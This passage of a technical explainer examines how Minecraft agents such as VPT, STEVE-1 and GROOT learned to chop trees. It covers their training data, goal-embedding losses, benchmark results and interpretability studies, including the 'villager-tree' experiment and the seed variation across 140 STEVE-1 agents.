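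STEVE-1's behavior does not show which weights it started from either. Both the early-game clone and VPT's diamond-seeking agent sought out wood unprompted, and Lifshitz and colleagues say that VPT's reward-trained agents all act quite similarly. STEVE-1 seldom broke wood when given video goals for other tasks, so goal training and guidance together seem to have suppressed much of the habit in either case.

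### What the human players were doing

STEVE-1's training data consists of 53.9 million frames, or about 750 hours of play. Of these frames, 38.94 million come from human play and the other 14.96 million from play by VPT agents.

The human recordings are an equal mix of three tasks that OpenAI gave its contractors: building a house from scratch, building a house from supplied materials, and obtaining a diamond pickaxe. Lifshitz and colleagues left out the earlier recordings, which contained the contractors' ordinary survival play and most or all of the tree-chopping sessions that Baker and colleagues had requested. The tree-chopping sessions therefore probably contributed little or nothing directly to STEVE-1's wood gathering.

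Two of the tasks still gave people plenty of reason to gather wood. For the task of building a house from scratch, Baker and colleagues suggested crafted wooden items such as doors and fences. For the diamond pickaxe task, they asked players not to look for villages, where players might have found tools without crafting them.

Players who built the house from supplied materials, by contrast, needed wood but did not have to chop any. *Contractor Demonstrations*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions and setup code, shows that every player began with a stone axe, pickaxe and shovel, a crafting table and at least 128 planks, the equivalent of 32 logs.

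In about a third of STEVE-1's human data, people already have planks and are mostly building, while in much of the rest they start with nothing. If STEVE-1 stopped chopping trees when someone gave it planks, it could simply be imitating this difference in the data.

Relabeling also removes the players' larger purposes. Suppose one contractor chops a tree to make a door and another chops one to make a pickaxe. In both cases, STEVE-1's goal may be just a clip of a log breaking, so training treats the two players' chopping as examples of the same goal. This would encourage a single chopping skill that STEVE-1 can use for many projects, but teach it little about which projects need wood.

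STEVE-1's abilities fit this explanation. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it cannot build a house or obtain a diamond, although these were the contractors' tasks in all of its human recordings. It did learn many of the short activities that make up those tasks, including collecting wood.

### How much of the play came from reward-trained agents

Lifshitz and colleagues generated the remaining frames with five VPT agents. Three were clones: the foundation model, the early-game clone and the house-building clone. The other two had been trained with reward, one starting from the foundation model and the other from the house-building clone. They did not use the agent that had learned to make diamond pickaxes.

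In each episode, two of these agents shared control of one player. Control had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at every step, so each turn lasted about 50 seconds on average. The player also spun by a random amount about every 37 seconds. Lifshitz and colleagues wanted examples of an agent suddenly changing tasks, which they thought would make STEVE-1 easier to steer. After a switch, the player's recent behavior predicts its next actions less well, which makes the goal more useful to the policy.

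They avoided pairing the two reward-trained agents because the two behaved so similarly. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the data those agents produced. Five agents can form ten pairs, of which nine were allowed. Three of the nine consist of two clones, and six combine a clone with a reward-trained agent. If Lifshitz and colleagues drew the allowed pairs evenly, and each agent in a pair played half the time, the reward-trained agents' share of the generated frames was

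6/9 × 1/2 = 1/3.

That is about 5 million frames, or 9% of all the training data. The estimate does not depend much on how they drew the pairs. If they picked one agent at random and then a permitted partner, the share would be 35% of the generated frames and just under 10% of all the training data. If they had also allowed the two reward-trained agents to play together, the share of all the training data would have been about 11%.

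The table combines this estimate with the human recordings, assuming that the equal mix of tasks refers to frames.

| Who played | Frames (millions) | Hours | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People building a house from scratch | 13.0 | 180 | 24% |
| People building with supplied materials | 13.0 | 180 | 24% |
| People seeking a diamond pickaxe | 13.0 | 180 | 24% |
| VPT clones | 10.0 | 139 | 19% |
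| Reward-trained VPT agents | 5.0 | 69 | 9% |

The reward-trained agents' share of the wood gathering could be quite different from 9%. They may have gone to trees more reliably than the clones, but may also have stopped gathering sooner. VPT's diamond-seeking agent, for example, rarely collected more than the five logs it needed.

Their share of the stone gathering may well be larger. Of the three clones, only the house-building one regularly mines stone. Among the human players, those building from scratch were supposed to avoid building with stone, and those given materials already had stone tools. The stone mining therefore probably came mainly from the people seeking diamonds, the house-building clone and the reward-trained agents.

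### Reward without a reward term

Behavioral cloning copies an action the same way whether a person or a reward-trained agent took it. If reinforcement learning made an agent more likely to walk to a tree, STEVE-1 can learn that tendency by imitating the agent, without receiving a reward. STEVE-1 also partly imitates these agents when it has no instruction.

Still, reward is unlikely to be the main source of STEVE-1's wood gathering. VPT's behavior-cloned models chopped trees before any training with rewards, most of STEVE-1's data shows people or these models playing, and a version of STEVE-1 that began goal training from the foundation model could also chop. But that version also trained on the mixed data, so it does not show what STEVE-1 would have learned without any influence from reward.

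It is hard to tell from STEVE-1's behavior whether the human recordings or the reward-trained agents influenced it. About a third of the human recordings show people trying to get a diamond pickaxe, the item VPT's reward was designed to encourage. Both the people and the agents followed the usual crafting order from logs to stone, so STEVE-1 could have learned it from either.

A cleaner experiment would start from the foundation model and run the same goal training on human recordings alone. Adding the clones' play, and then the reward-trained agents' play, would show how much each changes the number of logs the agent collects when asked for wood, asked for something else or given no goal. GROOT comes closer to the human-only condition because it learned from contractor recordings without starting from VPT's weights.

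## GROOT: video instructions learned from human play alone

GROOT has a policy network similar to VPT's, chooses among the same 8,461 button combinations and learned from recordings that OpenAI had commissioned for VPT. But instead of fine-tuning VPT, its developers trained it from scratch in 2023, without rewards or recordings of other agents playing. Of the three agents, GROOT therefore gives the cleanest evidence of what an agent can learn from human play alone.

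Only the part of the network that processes images had earlier training. *GROOT* used EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, for this part, and CraftJarvis's documentation for a later version specifies weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. This training helps a network tell shapes and textures apart, but it involves no actions and doesn't teach anything about playing Minecraft.

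GROOT learned from about 2,000 hours of recorded contractor play. (The paper also gives 1.6 billion frames, but 2,000 hours at 20 frames a second is only about 144 million.) The paper describes the recordings as the data behind VPT's inverse dynamics model, which would include the sessions in which Baker and colleagues asked contractors to mostly chop trees. STEVE-1's training data left out most or all of those sessions. The recordings also come with a log of game events, such as breaking a block or crafting an item, but the GROOT team did not train on it, so the agent had no labels for what a player was trying to do.

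### Turning a clip into a goal

A user instructs GROOT by showing it a clip of someone doing the task. The clip lasts 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, eight times as long as STEVE-1's goal clips. The GROOT team wanted instructions that could show how to do a task as well as its result, since a picture of a finished house shows little about how to build it.

STEVE-1 relies on the existing MineCLIP network to turn clips into goals. GROOT has its own video encoder, which learned at the same time as the policy. They work together as follows:

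1. The image network summarizes each frame of the clip as a list of numbers.
2. A transformer relates all the frames to one another, looking both forward and backward in time, and collects the result in a single summary.
3. From that summary, the encoder computes an average and a spread for each number in the goal embedding. During training it draws the numbers at random from this range, and during play it uses the averages.
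4. The policy reads the goal embedding at each of its four transformer blocks and predicts the next action from the goal and the frames it has seen so far.

The policy reads the goal through cross-attention, a mechanism that uses the policy's current state to look up information in the goal embeddings. According to *GROOT*, this lets the policy check how much of the task remains. But the main version has only one goal embedding, so the lookup returns the same content at every moment, and the rest of the policy has to track how far the task has progressed. A version with three embeddings did worse on five of six tasks. The drop was large for grass, from 23.8 pieces collected to 5.6, but small for stone, from 12.2 to 11.2.

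For training, the team cut the recordings into segments of 128 frames. The encoder processed a whole segment and produced a goal, and the policy then learned to predict the player's actions in that same segment, one frame at a time. This is behavioral cloning with an extra input, a summary of what the player is about to do.

Giving the policy a summary of the future is risky because the goal could simply contain the player's movements, such as "forward for two seconds, then left". The policy could use it to copy that segment almost perfectly, but the goal would be useless in a new world where the trees stand somewhere else. The second part of GROOT's training loss is meant to limit how much information the goal contains.

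### Where the loss comes from

*GROOT* derives this loss from the problem of predicting what happens next in a video. Suppose a player with an axe is standing in a grassland with a tree ahead. Predicting the next few seconds requires knowing how the game works and whether the player means to chop the tree or walk past it. The goal embedding should supply the player's intention and little else.

Call the frames up to time t the past, the remaining frames the future, and both together the clip. The aim is to make log p(future | past) as large as possible. Let z be the goal, which nobody observes. The video encoder estimates it from the whole clip, giving a distribution q(z | clip). Summing over possible goals,

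p(future | past) = Σ_z q(z | clip) × [p(future, z | past) / q(z | clip)],

which is an average of the ratio in brackets, weighted by q. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Applying it and separating the terms gives

log p(future | past) ≥ E[log p(future | past, z)] − KL(q(z | clip), p(z | past)),

where E is the average over goals drawn from q. Here p(z | past) comes from another encoder, which guesses the goal from the past alone.

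The first term still requires predicting images. To replace them with actions, the derivation splits each step into the policy's choice and the game's response:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, z) = Σₐ π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, z) × p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a).

Bayes' rule rewrites the game's response in terms of p(a | o₁, …, oₜ₊₁), the probability of an action given the frames before and after it. That is what an inverse dynamics model estimates. A second use of Jensen's inequality then leaves log π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, z), averaged over the actions that the inverse dynamics model considers likely, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. So a policy can improve the prediction of future frames by getting better at predicting the player's actions. The contractor recordings include the true actions, so GROOT did not need an inverse dynamics model in practice. Its loss is the sum over each segment of

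−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z) + λ · KL(q(z | clip), p(z | past)),

with λ set to 0.01.

The KL term is small when the goal is predictable from the past, and it grows with every detail that only the future reveals. Recording whether the player chops a tree or walks past it adds little to the term and greatly improves the predicted actions, while recording every mouse movement adds much more. This term limits the information in a goal, unlike VPT's KL penalty during reinforcement learning, which kept a policy close to human behavior.

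*GROOT* reports that, in ten episodes per task, the agent collected 1.5 times as much wood and twice as much seagrass with the KL term as without it, but did about equally well at shooting a bow either way. The team's explanation is that the agent can shoot a bow anywhere but has to find trees and seagrass in terrain that differs from the clip.

This loss doesn't prevent default gathering, though, because the policy can still learn to chop whenever a forest is in view, regardless of the goal. It also teaches little about prerequisites, because GROOT's goals, like STEVE-1's, cover only a few seconds of play.

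### Thirty tasks, most with tools supplied

The GROOT team tested the agent on Minecraft SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks the team designed, with five in each of six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. The team recorded ten 30-second videos of each agent on every task, and three experienced players did the same tasks for comparison. GROOT's instructions were clips of people doing the task in a different type of landscape. For STEVE-1's video goals, the team picked the 16 frames that best showed the task from the same recordings.

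People familiar with Minecraft then compared 1,500 pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that better fit the task. The team converted these choices into Elo and TrueSkill ratings, which produced the same ranking.

| Player | How it learned | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | | 34.2 |
| GROOT | Contractor recordings | 29.1 |
| STEVE-1, video goals | VPT, then goal training | 25.8 |
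| STEVE-1, text goals | VPT, then goal training | 24.6 |
| VPT early-game clone | Web video, then opening minutes | 22.2 |
| VPT foundation model | Web video | 20.7 |
| VPT diamond-seeking agent | Web video, then opening minutes, then reward | 19.2 |

The uncertainty on each rating is about 1 point. The Elo ratings in the team's conference slides for *GROOT* are 2034 for people, 1829 for GROOT, 1679 for STEVE-1 and 1500 for VPT. If two players' ratings are R_A and R_B, the first should win a share of comparisons equal to

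1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

GROOT would therefore beat STEVE-1 about 70% of the time and lose to a person about 76% of the time.

VPT's low ratings are a poor measure of its skills, because it received no instructions and could do a task only if its usual behavior happened to include it.

GROOT did best on building and tool use. According to the slides, it was the only agent with any success at three of the harder tasks: enchanting a sword, building a snow golem, and digging down three blocks and filling the hole above. It built the snow golem in 60% of attempts. The team attributes many failures to the agent struggling to recognize the small pictures of carried items, which led it to pick the wrong block or bucket.

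SkillForge cannot show whether an agent gathers materials because it needs them. In 23 of the 30 tasks, the player starts with the necessary tools or materials. The crafting-table task comes with a stack of planks, the pillar task with a stack of dirt, and even the wood-collecting task with an iron axe. The other seven, such as collecting dirt or climbing a mountain, don't require wood or stone. The hole-filling task comes closest to requiring preparation, because the agent digs up the dirt it later places, but the digging is part of the instruction clip.

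The benchmark would be better suited to measuring default gathering, since an agent with a stack of planks has little reason to look for a tree. The team did not count logs across the tasks, but its grading scales are indirect evidence. In 18 of the 30 tasks, the lowest grade is for an agent that runs off, while attacking a tree is the lowest grade only in the task of setting trees on fire. This is weak evidence about GROOT in particular, because the scales applied to all the agents and most tasks took place on plains, where trees are scarce.

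Zhao and colleagues later drew on the benchmark for experiments in which they improved STEVE-1 by adjusting only the goal embedding.

### A diamond, starting with the pickaxe

The GROOT team also tested whether the agent could combine two instructions over ten minutes. The agent started on a plain with a diamond pickaxe and a night-vision effect that made ore visible underground. The first instruction was a clip of someone digging straight down. Once the agent dropped below layer 12, where diamonds are fairly common, the instruction switched automatically to a clip of horizontal mining.

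GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs (16%), while STEVE-1 found none in 25. In the run that *GROOT* shows in detail, the agent stayed at the same depth for a long time and found diamonds about 11,000 steps into the 12,000-step run. STEVE-1 soon drifted down to the unbreakable bedrock and got stuck, even though the team tried various clips to keep it level.

Four successes against none is a small difference. If the two agents had been equally good, all four successes would have had about a 5% chance of going to GROOT. But STEVE-1 also found no diamonds in 50 attempts at a similar test that *MineDreamer* later reported, and the two agents' mining looked different throughout. A 16-frame clip of horizontal mining shows a player hitting stone, while a longer one also shows the player moving forward at a constant height.

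The agent never has to make a pickaxe in this test, so it skips nearly all the gathering that a diamond normally requires. GROOT's 16% is therefore not comparable with the almost 20% that VPT's reward-trained agent reached starting with nothing.

### What different clips share

To examine the goal space, the GROOT team took 1,000 segments of each of seven activities, including chopping trees, mining ores, crafting pickaxes and harvesting crops, from the contractor recordings. The team found the segments using the log of game events. A tree-chopping segment, for example, is the 128 frames before an oak or birch log broke. The team then plotted the goal embeddings with t-SNE, a method that shows long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and keeps similar ones together as far as possible.

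The seven activities were mixed together on the map before training, but afterward each mostly formed its own cluster. The encoder never received labels for these activities, so it must have learned to tell them apart by how the videos looked and what the players did. The clusters might partly reflect scenery, since players chop trees in forests and mine ores in caves, but the image network could already distinguish many scenes before training, when the activities were still mixed together.

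Some clips still overlapped. *GROOT* attributes this to activities that share a behavior, such as chopping trees and harvesting crops, which both largely reuse the skill of attacking repeatedly. Crafting a pickaxe requires wood, but players don't attack while crafting, and crafting clips had their own cluster. So the map groups activities by what players do within a few seconds, not by which materials they will need later.

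In another experiment, the team joined a clip of tree chopping to a clip of hunting, shortened the result to the normal length, and used it as a single instruction. The goal embeddings of such joined clips fell between those of the two original activities. GROOT collected wood when it started in a forest and killed animals when it started on a plain. Over ten episodes per condition, it did each about 60% as well as with a clip of that activity alone. The same goal can therefore lead to different behavior in different surroundings, and more than one goal can lead the agent to chop trees.

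A preliminary experiment with text points the same way. The team replaced the video encoder with BERT, a language network, and trained it to produce goals from phrases such as "mine block oak log". They left the policy's weights unchanged. Results over 30-second episodes were:

| Item | Before text training | After text training |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| Wood | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Stone | 1.8 | 11.5 |
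| Dirt | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The increase in wood shows that a new kind of instruction can trigger a chopping skill the policy already has. The "before" column is also the closest thing to a test of GROOT without an instruction, because the embeddings had no learned connection to the words before training. The agent collected only about a ninth as much wood then as it did after training, which suggests that it doesn't chop trees by default.

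This is only suggestive. An arbitrary embedding may be unlike any goal in the training data, and it could disrupt the agent's habits instead of leaving them intact. The results also cover just ten episodes per item. The agent almost certainly started the stone task with a pickaxe, because a player cannot break 11 stones by hand in 30 seconds. If it started the other tasks with suitable tools too, these counts come from a point in the game when a player has already done some gathering.

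### A habit of wandering

On some tasks, such as making obsidian from buckets of water and lava, GROOT mixed the instructed task with traveling around. The GROOT team concluded that this was a bias from training and used STEVE-1's guidance formula to reduce it.

GROOT was never trained to play without a goal, so the team replaced STEVE-1's no-goal scores with GROOT's scores when the goal is a clip of someone traveling freely. This makes actions less likely if they fit traveling better than the task. A weight λ of about 1.5 improved success at making obsidian, building a snow golem, enchanting a sword and filling a hole. *GROOT* gives a weight of about 6.5 for STEVE-1. Its researchers suggest that VPT mixed different players' behavior too smoothly because it learned without goals, so STEVE-1's instructions needed much more amplification. GROOT had a goal for every action from the start of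 training.

That explanation is plausible, but the two weights are not directly comparable. They multiply different things, because a clip of traveling is itself an instruction. The GROOT team also chose its weight for building and crafting, while Lifshitz and colleagues studied theirs mostly for collecting items.

The formula also affects default gathering differently. Suppose GROOT has a habit of chopping trees, so that chopping scores 1.0 with the obsidian clip but only 0.5 with the travel clip. With a weight of 1.5, guidance raises the score to 2.5 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. Subtracting travel could therefore make a gathering habit more visible. The team reported that guidance helped and mentioned no problem with tree chopping. However, the obsidian task starts on a plain, and some of the seemingly aimless travel there might be what players do when they want wood and cannot see any trees.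 Counting the logs GROOT collects in a forest under unrelated clips would be a better test.

### Learning to chop from scratch

GROOT learned to collect wood when trained from scratch, but a version of STEVE-1 that was also trained from scratch could not find and chop down trees. Both learned by imitation, so the difference must come from the details of their training or testing. Nobody has tested these details one at a time, but several of them favor GROOT.

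GROOT had more human play to learn from: about 2,000 hours, probably including the tree-chopping sessions, against about 540 hours for STEVE-1.

Its image network also started from pretrained weights, and its frames had about three times as many pixels, which should make distant trees easier to recognize. It is unclear how much the pretraining helped. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested different starting weights for the successor's image network on a simulated robot arm that pushes colored blocks around a table. The agent succeeded 76% of the time with random weights, 80% with weights trained on ImageNet and 82% with weights from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. But finding a tree in a Minecraft landscape is harder than telling a few colored blocks apart on a plain table, so pretraining on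 images may matter more for chopping trees.

GROOT's policy also receives its own previous action as an input. *GROOT* reports that this sped up training and made the agent's actions more consistent, and calls it especially useful when training from scratch. It would be particularly useful for chopping, because a log breaks only if the agent keeps attacking, and after an attack the best prediction is usually another attack.

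The tests also differed, perhaps by more than the training did. Lifshitz and colleagues' agent had to break logs by hand. In SkillForge's wood task, the agent gets an iron axe, which cuts the number of attack actions per log from 60 to about 10. An agent that continues attacking with probability 0.95 at each step would finish about 60% of the logs it starts breaking with the axe, but only about 5% of those it starts by hand. The SkillForge task also always starts in a forest, so the agent doesn't have to travel far to find a tree.

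GROOT shows that an agent can learn to find and chop trees from human recordings without VPT's weights or any reward. It is unclear whether GROOT could gather wood reliably by hand. An easy check would be to run GROOT on the wood task without the axe, and then run the random-start version of STEVE-1 on the same task with an axe.

### GROOT-2 and the problem of copied movements

*GROOT* acknowledges that performance depends heavily on which clip a user chooses, and suggests that the agent's goals do not always match what people mean by a clip. Some of the same researchers examined the problem in *GROOT-2* in December 2024.

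Cai and colleagues describe two ways in which GROOT's training could go wrong. One is "mechanical imitation", in which the goal specifies almost every action and the policy ignores its surroundings. In their example, a clip shows a player walking forward to mine a diamond, and an agent that copies the player's path in a different cave may walk into lava. The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the goal contains no useful information and the policy does whatever players usually do in that situation.

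They place training outcomes between these extremes with the ratio

R = cloning loss / (cloning loss + KL term).

The ratio is near 0 for mechanical imitation, because the policy copies each clip almost perfectly, and near 1 for posterior collapse, because the goal adds no information beyond the first frames. Solutions with quite different ratios can have similar total losses, so the loss alone does not determine which kind of goal the encoder learns.

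The first failure is clear in the robot arm task, where GROOT succeeded only 8% of the time after Cai and colleagues trained it on that task. It traced the same path as the arm in the clip and ignored the blocks' colors and shapes. They saw something similar with hunting in Minecraft, where GROOT kept repeating the attack action instead of following the animal. Repeating the attack would do less harm with trees, which don't move.

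GROOT-2's main change is to add text labels to part of the data, about 35% in Minecraft. The labels come from the log of game events that GROOT had ignored, and ChatGPT turned each event into a description. For a labeled clip, a text encoder produces a goal z from the description, and training minimizes

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z) − β log q(z | clip),

with β set to 0.1. The first part trains the policy to imitate the player when it has the text as its goal. The second trains the video encoder to give a high probability to that same goal when it sees the clip. A clip of someone breaking an oak log should then produce a goal close to the one for the words "oak log", however the player moved. Unlabeled clips still use a loss much like GROOT's.

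Cai and colleagues expanded SkillForge to 100 tasks and ran each one 30 times. The table gives success rates with video instructions, except for VPT, which had none. The last column weights each group by its number of tasks.

| Agent | Mining (20 tasks) | Crafting (20 tasks) | Hunting (10 tasks) | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 7% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| STEVE-1 | 10% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
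| GROOT | 22% | 15% | 28% | 30% |
| GROOT-2 | 36% | 27% | 48% | 43% |

STEVE-1 beat GROOT on the five crafting tasks in SkillForge, a smaller benchmark, but did worse than GROOT on this set of 20. Its earlier lead may have depended on a few items that it makes unusually well, such as the crafting table.

GROOT-2 followed video instructions better on five tasks, including chopping trees, as Cai and colleagues trained it on more unlabeled human play.

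The labeled clips also include at most 2,000 for each of 1,518 kinds of event, so common actions such as breaking logs or mining cobblestone cannot dominate the labels as they might dominate the recordings. But each clip starts only 112 frames, or 5.6 seconds, before the event, so the labels will rarely connect a pickaxe with the trees that supplied its wood.

Cutting video at a fixed length can also split one activity and include the start of another. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) instead looks for the boundaries between skills, using a network's errors in predicting the player's actions. It also uses the game's event log to catch changes that don't show up in the errors, such as the end of crafting, when the mouse makes no abrupt movement. Its video-following agent builds on GROOT. Cleaner boundaries could help such an agent separate chopping from crafting,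 but learning that crafting depends on chopping would require training examples that include both.

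## What has been found inside these networks

Researchers have to look inside an agent's network to learn whether it uses the same parts when it gathers logs under different instructions, because they can't determine this from the number of logs collected. In VPT and STEVE-1, they have found components involved in attacking and crafting, and good evidence that anything resembling a tree can trigger chopping. Nobody has found a component that represents wood as a means to something else, but hardly anyone has looked for one.

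In the most detailed study, *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues examined a VPT agent that had been trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Its reported success rates match those of the run that started from the early-game clone. Both human recordings and rewards shaped the agent's network, so VPT policies trained only by cloning may differ internally.

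### What VPT attends to

VPT's transformer has four layers of 16 attention heads. A head is a component that selects which frames to draw information from. It gives frame i the weight

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ),

where the numbers in q come from the current frame and those in kᵢ from frame i. It then passes on an average of the information from all the frames, using these weights. The heads can reach back 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. When the agent succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes three to ten minutes, so it must work out which step it has reached without seeing most of what it did.

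Jucys and colleagues found that some attention heads always attend to the last three or four frames, and that heads also keep attending to a few earlier key frames, such as the moment a dirt or cobblestone block broke or the pop-up message after the agent made a stone pickaxe. The recent frames may indicate what the agent is doing. The key frames may indicate how far it has got in the crafting order, though Jucys and colleagues call this interpretation speculative.

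Several heads have recognizable roles. The first number below is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Head | Role |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open |
| 0.9 | Attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory screen is changing |
| 1.2 | Attends mostly to every fourth frame |
| 2.2 | Attends to the current frame when the agent looks up, for example to chop logs overhead |
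| 3.3 | Gives a distinctive output while the agent prepares to use a crafting table |

Head 3.3 comes closest to a part that serves several purposes. Its pattern begins as soon as the previous step is finished, continues while the agent places the crafting table, and stops once the table is open. This happens each time the agent needs a table, whichever tool it makes next. But these uses are all part of crafting, and the head's activity alone does not show that the agent depends on it.

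Researchers test whether a network depends on a component by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Joseph, Zholus and colleagues looked for the circuits behind VPT's diamond mining and the steps leading up to it, including collecting logs. They replaced each attention head's output with its average, one head at a time. Removing head 0.9 in this way clearly changed how the network scored attacking relative to other actions, but the agent did its tasks about as well as before.

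A head can contribute to chopping without being necessary for it, because the agent is already so likely to attack. According to Jucys and colleagues, the agent's probability of attacking a tree right in front of it is often above 99.99%. At 99.99%, it would complete the 60 attack actions needed for a log without a break 99.4% of the time. If removing a head cut the odds of attacking to about a seventh, the probability would still be 99.93%, and the agent would finish about 96% of its logs without a break.

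Jucys and colleagues also tried smaller interventions. They recorded one 15-second episode, then set to zero each of the 8,192 numbers output by the heads, one at a time, at every frame. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was unsure whether to attack, not when the probability was already near 0% or 100%. They got almost the same result using log probabilities and concluded that the way networks turn scores into probabilities was not the whole explanation. That check is weak when the probability is near 100%, because the log probability also barely changes there. The odds of attacking would be a better measure.

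### The villager under the leaves

Computer vision systems often recognize objects by features that merely tend to appear with them. To test whether VPT recognized trees this way, Jucys and colleagues looked for villagers, the game's computer-controlled people, standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they soon ran off and it stopped attacking. So the researchers built what they call a villager-tree, with a villager in brown clothes in place of an oak's trunk and leaves and logs above. Four invisible blocks kept the villager from leaving.

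The agent went for the villager-tree most of the time. In about 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. In the 15-second recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs overhead, as it would with a real tree. In another run it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which was empty. VPT normally checks its inventory after attacking a tree, so it seems to have followed its usual routine even though it had collected no wood.

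Jucys and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the picture affects the network's output. The maps suggest that, from a distance, VPT responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk. However, the network does respond somewhat differently to a villager and a trunk. When the researchers blocked every attack that the agent gave a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone and still chopped a real tree. It went on to make a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

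The case for chopping as a response to visual cues gets stronger when the cue comes from inside the network. Jucys and colleagues recorded the activations of an early layer, meaning the numbers it outputs, once in front of a tree and once in an empty field. They then changed that layer's activations h during play:

h → h + 3 × (h_tree − h_field).

The change turned attacking on and off. The agent kept punching the air with no tree nearby, and with the sign reversed, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. The change also left the agent unable to do longer tasks, so the difference between the two pictures probably carries more information than whether a tree is present.

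VPT uses recent frames as well as the current one. When Jucys and colleagues wiped the agent's memory at every step, it barely reached a tree, slowly chopped one log and never crafted anything. When they instead interrupted its chopping with 128 frames of solid red, the attack probability returned to nearly 100% within a few frames of the game image coming back. The cue for chopping seems to be a tree plus a fraction of a second of recent play.

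None of this rules out a purpose behind the chopping. An agent that chops to get wood for a pickaxe could also mistake a villager for a trunk. The villager case is much better evidence of what triggers the chopping than of why the agent does it.

Giving the agent materials at the start tests more directly whether it gathers them for a purpose. Jucys and colleagues started it with four logs, more than enough for a crafting table. In the first episode, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find trees, but it took over 500 more episodes to see this again. In most of the others, the agent crafted with the logs and carried on. So it does not search for trees under all conditions, though the GROOT team had seen it do so wherever it started. When it has logs, it usually moves on to the next step, either because it plans ahead or because it has learned to craft when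 it is carrying logs.

In another test, the agent held an iron pickaxe and faced both a tree and a block of diamond ore. It chose the tree in one run and the ore in the next. A diamond earned about 20 times as much reward as a log, but making a diamond pickaxe also requires sticks and a crafting table, both made from wood, so choosing the tree was not necessarily a mistake. Two runs are not enough to conclude much, and Jucys and colleagues present these trials as anecdotes.

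In a brief test, STEVE-1 was also told to "chop trees" in a village. It ran to a house and spent several minutes taking it apart. This resembles the way it punches the nearest animal when shown a clip of someone hitting a cow. The result suggests that STEVE-1 can also chop at things that are not trees, but it is a single example and no evidence about other instructions.

### 140 versions of STEVE-1

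Jucys and colleagues compared themselves to a behavioral biology lab with a single rat. If someone retrained VPT with different random numbers, the new agent might play just as well and leave the villager alone. *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) provides a collection of 140 agents, each made by putting VPT through STEVE-1's goal training. It also includes more than 1,000 checkpoints saved during training and a set of tools for examining them. The researchers used the same training settings for every agent and varied only the randomness, in a controlled way.

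Some runs differed in everything random, both the starting values of the new weights and the data. Others differed only in the last binary digit of one starting weight, which in the usual 32-bit format changes the weight by roughly one part in ten million. The agents from the second group still behaved almost as differently from one another as those from the first.

A likely explanation is that training amplifies small differences. The altered weight slightly changes the first update, which changes the next one a little more, and after thousands of updates the two networks differ substantially, even though they were trained on the same data.

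The agents were similarly capable on the kinds of task they had trained for but treated villagers differently. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%, though both were built from VPT with the same goal-training procedure. Human recordings and reward may explain why STEVE-1 agents chop trees at all, but what else triggers the chopping may depend a good deal on chance.

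The same caution applies to the counts of what STEVE-1 does unasked. Lifshitz and colleagues saw it break wood in nine of 100 episodes in which they had asked for something else, but all 100 episodes came from one agent. Other agents trained the same way might break wood in 2 or 25. The variation between agents may well be smaller here, because unrelated instructions in an ordinary landscape are closer to the training data than a penned-in villager, but someone would have to measure it.

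Even a set of 140 agents may be too small to include a rare behavior. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 512 agents trained by reward to reach a white line in a maze, differing only in random seed. Only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 512 STEVE-1 agents had a similar quirk, a set of 140 would have about a three in four chance of containing no example.

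*MultiSTEVE-1s* also reports that several of the known VPT attention heads kept their roles after STEVE-1's goal training. Their attention to the same important frame varied considerably in strength between agents and between checkpoints.

Like the comparison of starting weights, this suggests that goal training mostly redirects abilities VPT already had. If the parts VPT uses to track an attack or an open inventory are still in place, the agent can at least use the same parts for different instructions.

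Whether they use those parts for gathering is a separate question. A head that keeps its role through training could still be important under "chop a tree" and inactive under "build a tower". It could also be active under every instruction because it does something general, such as comparing the current frame with the previous one. Attention weights also show only where a head gets its information, and the rest of the network may use that information differently depending on the goal.

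### Looking for goals in a smaller game

Researchers searched more directly for instrumental goals in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled partly on Minecraft. As in Minecraft, a pickaxe requires a table and a table requires wood. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps, rewarding it for a range of achievements. It learned from reward alone and took no instructions. Its input was a list of symbols describing its surroundings and inventory, not an image.

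They first looked for goals in the agent's activations using linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, fitted to predict a chosen quantity. If a probe can predict that the agent will gather wood next, the network may represent that goal. They fitted probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with.

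The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the game's description of the scene, because the agent's next step was usually obvious from what it was carrying and what was nearby. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the activations contained extra information about goals. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations also did not make it pursue other goals.

They had more success with the weights. They gave the agent a little extra training with a single new reward, such as for killing cows, gathering wood or making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for it to match the retrained agent on the new reward.

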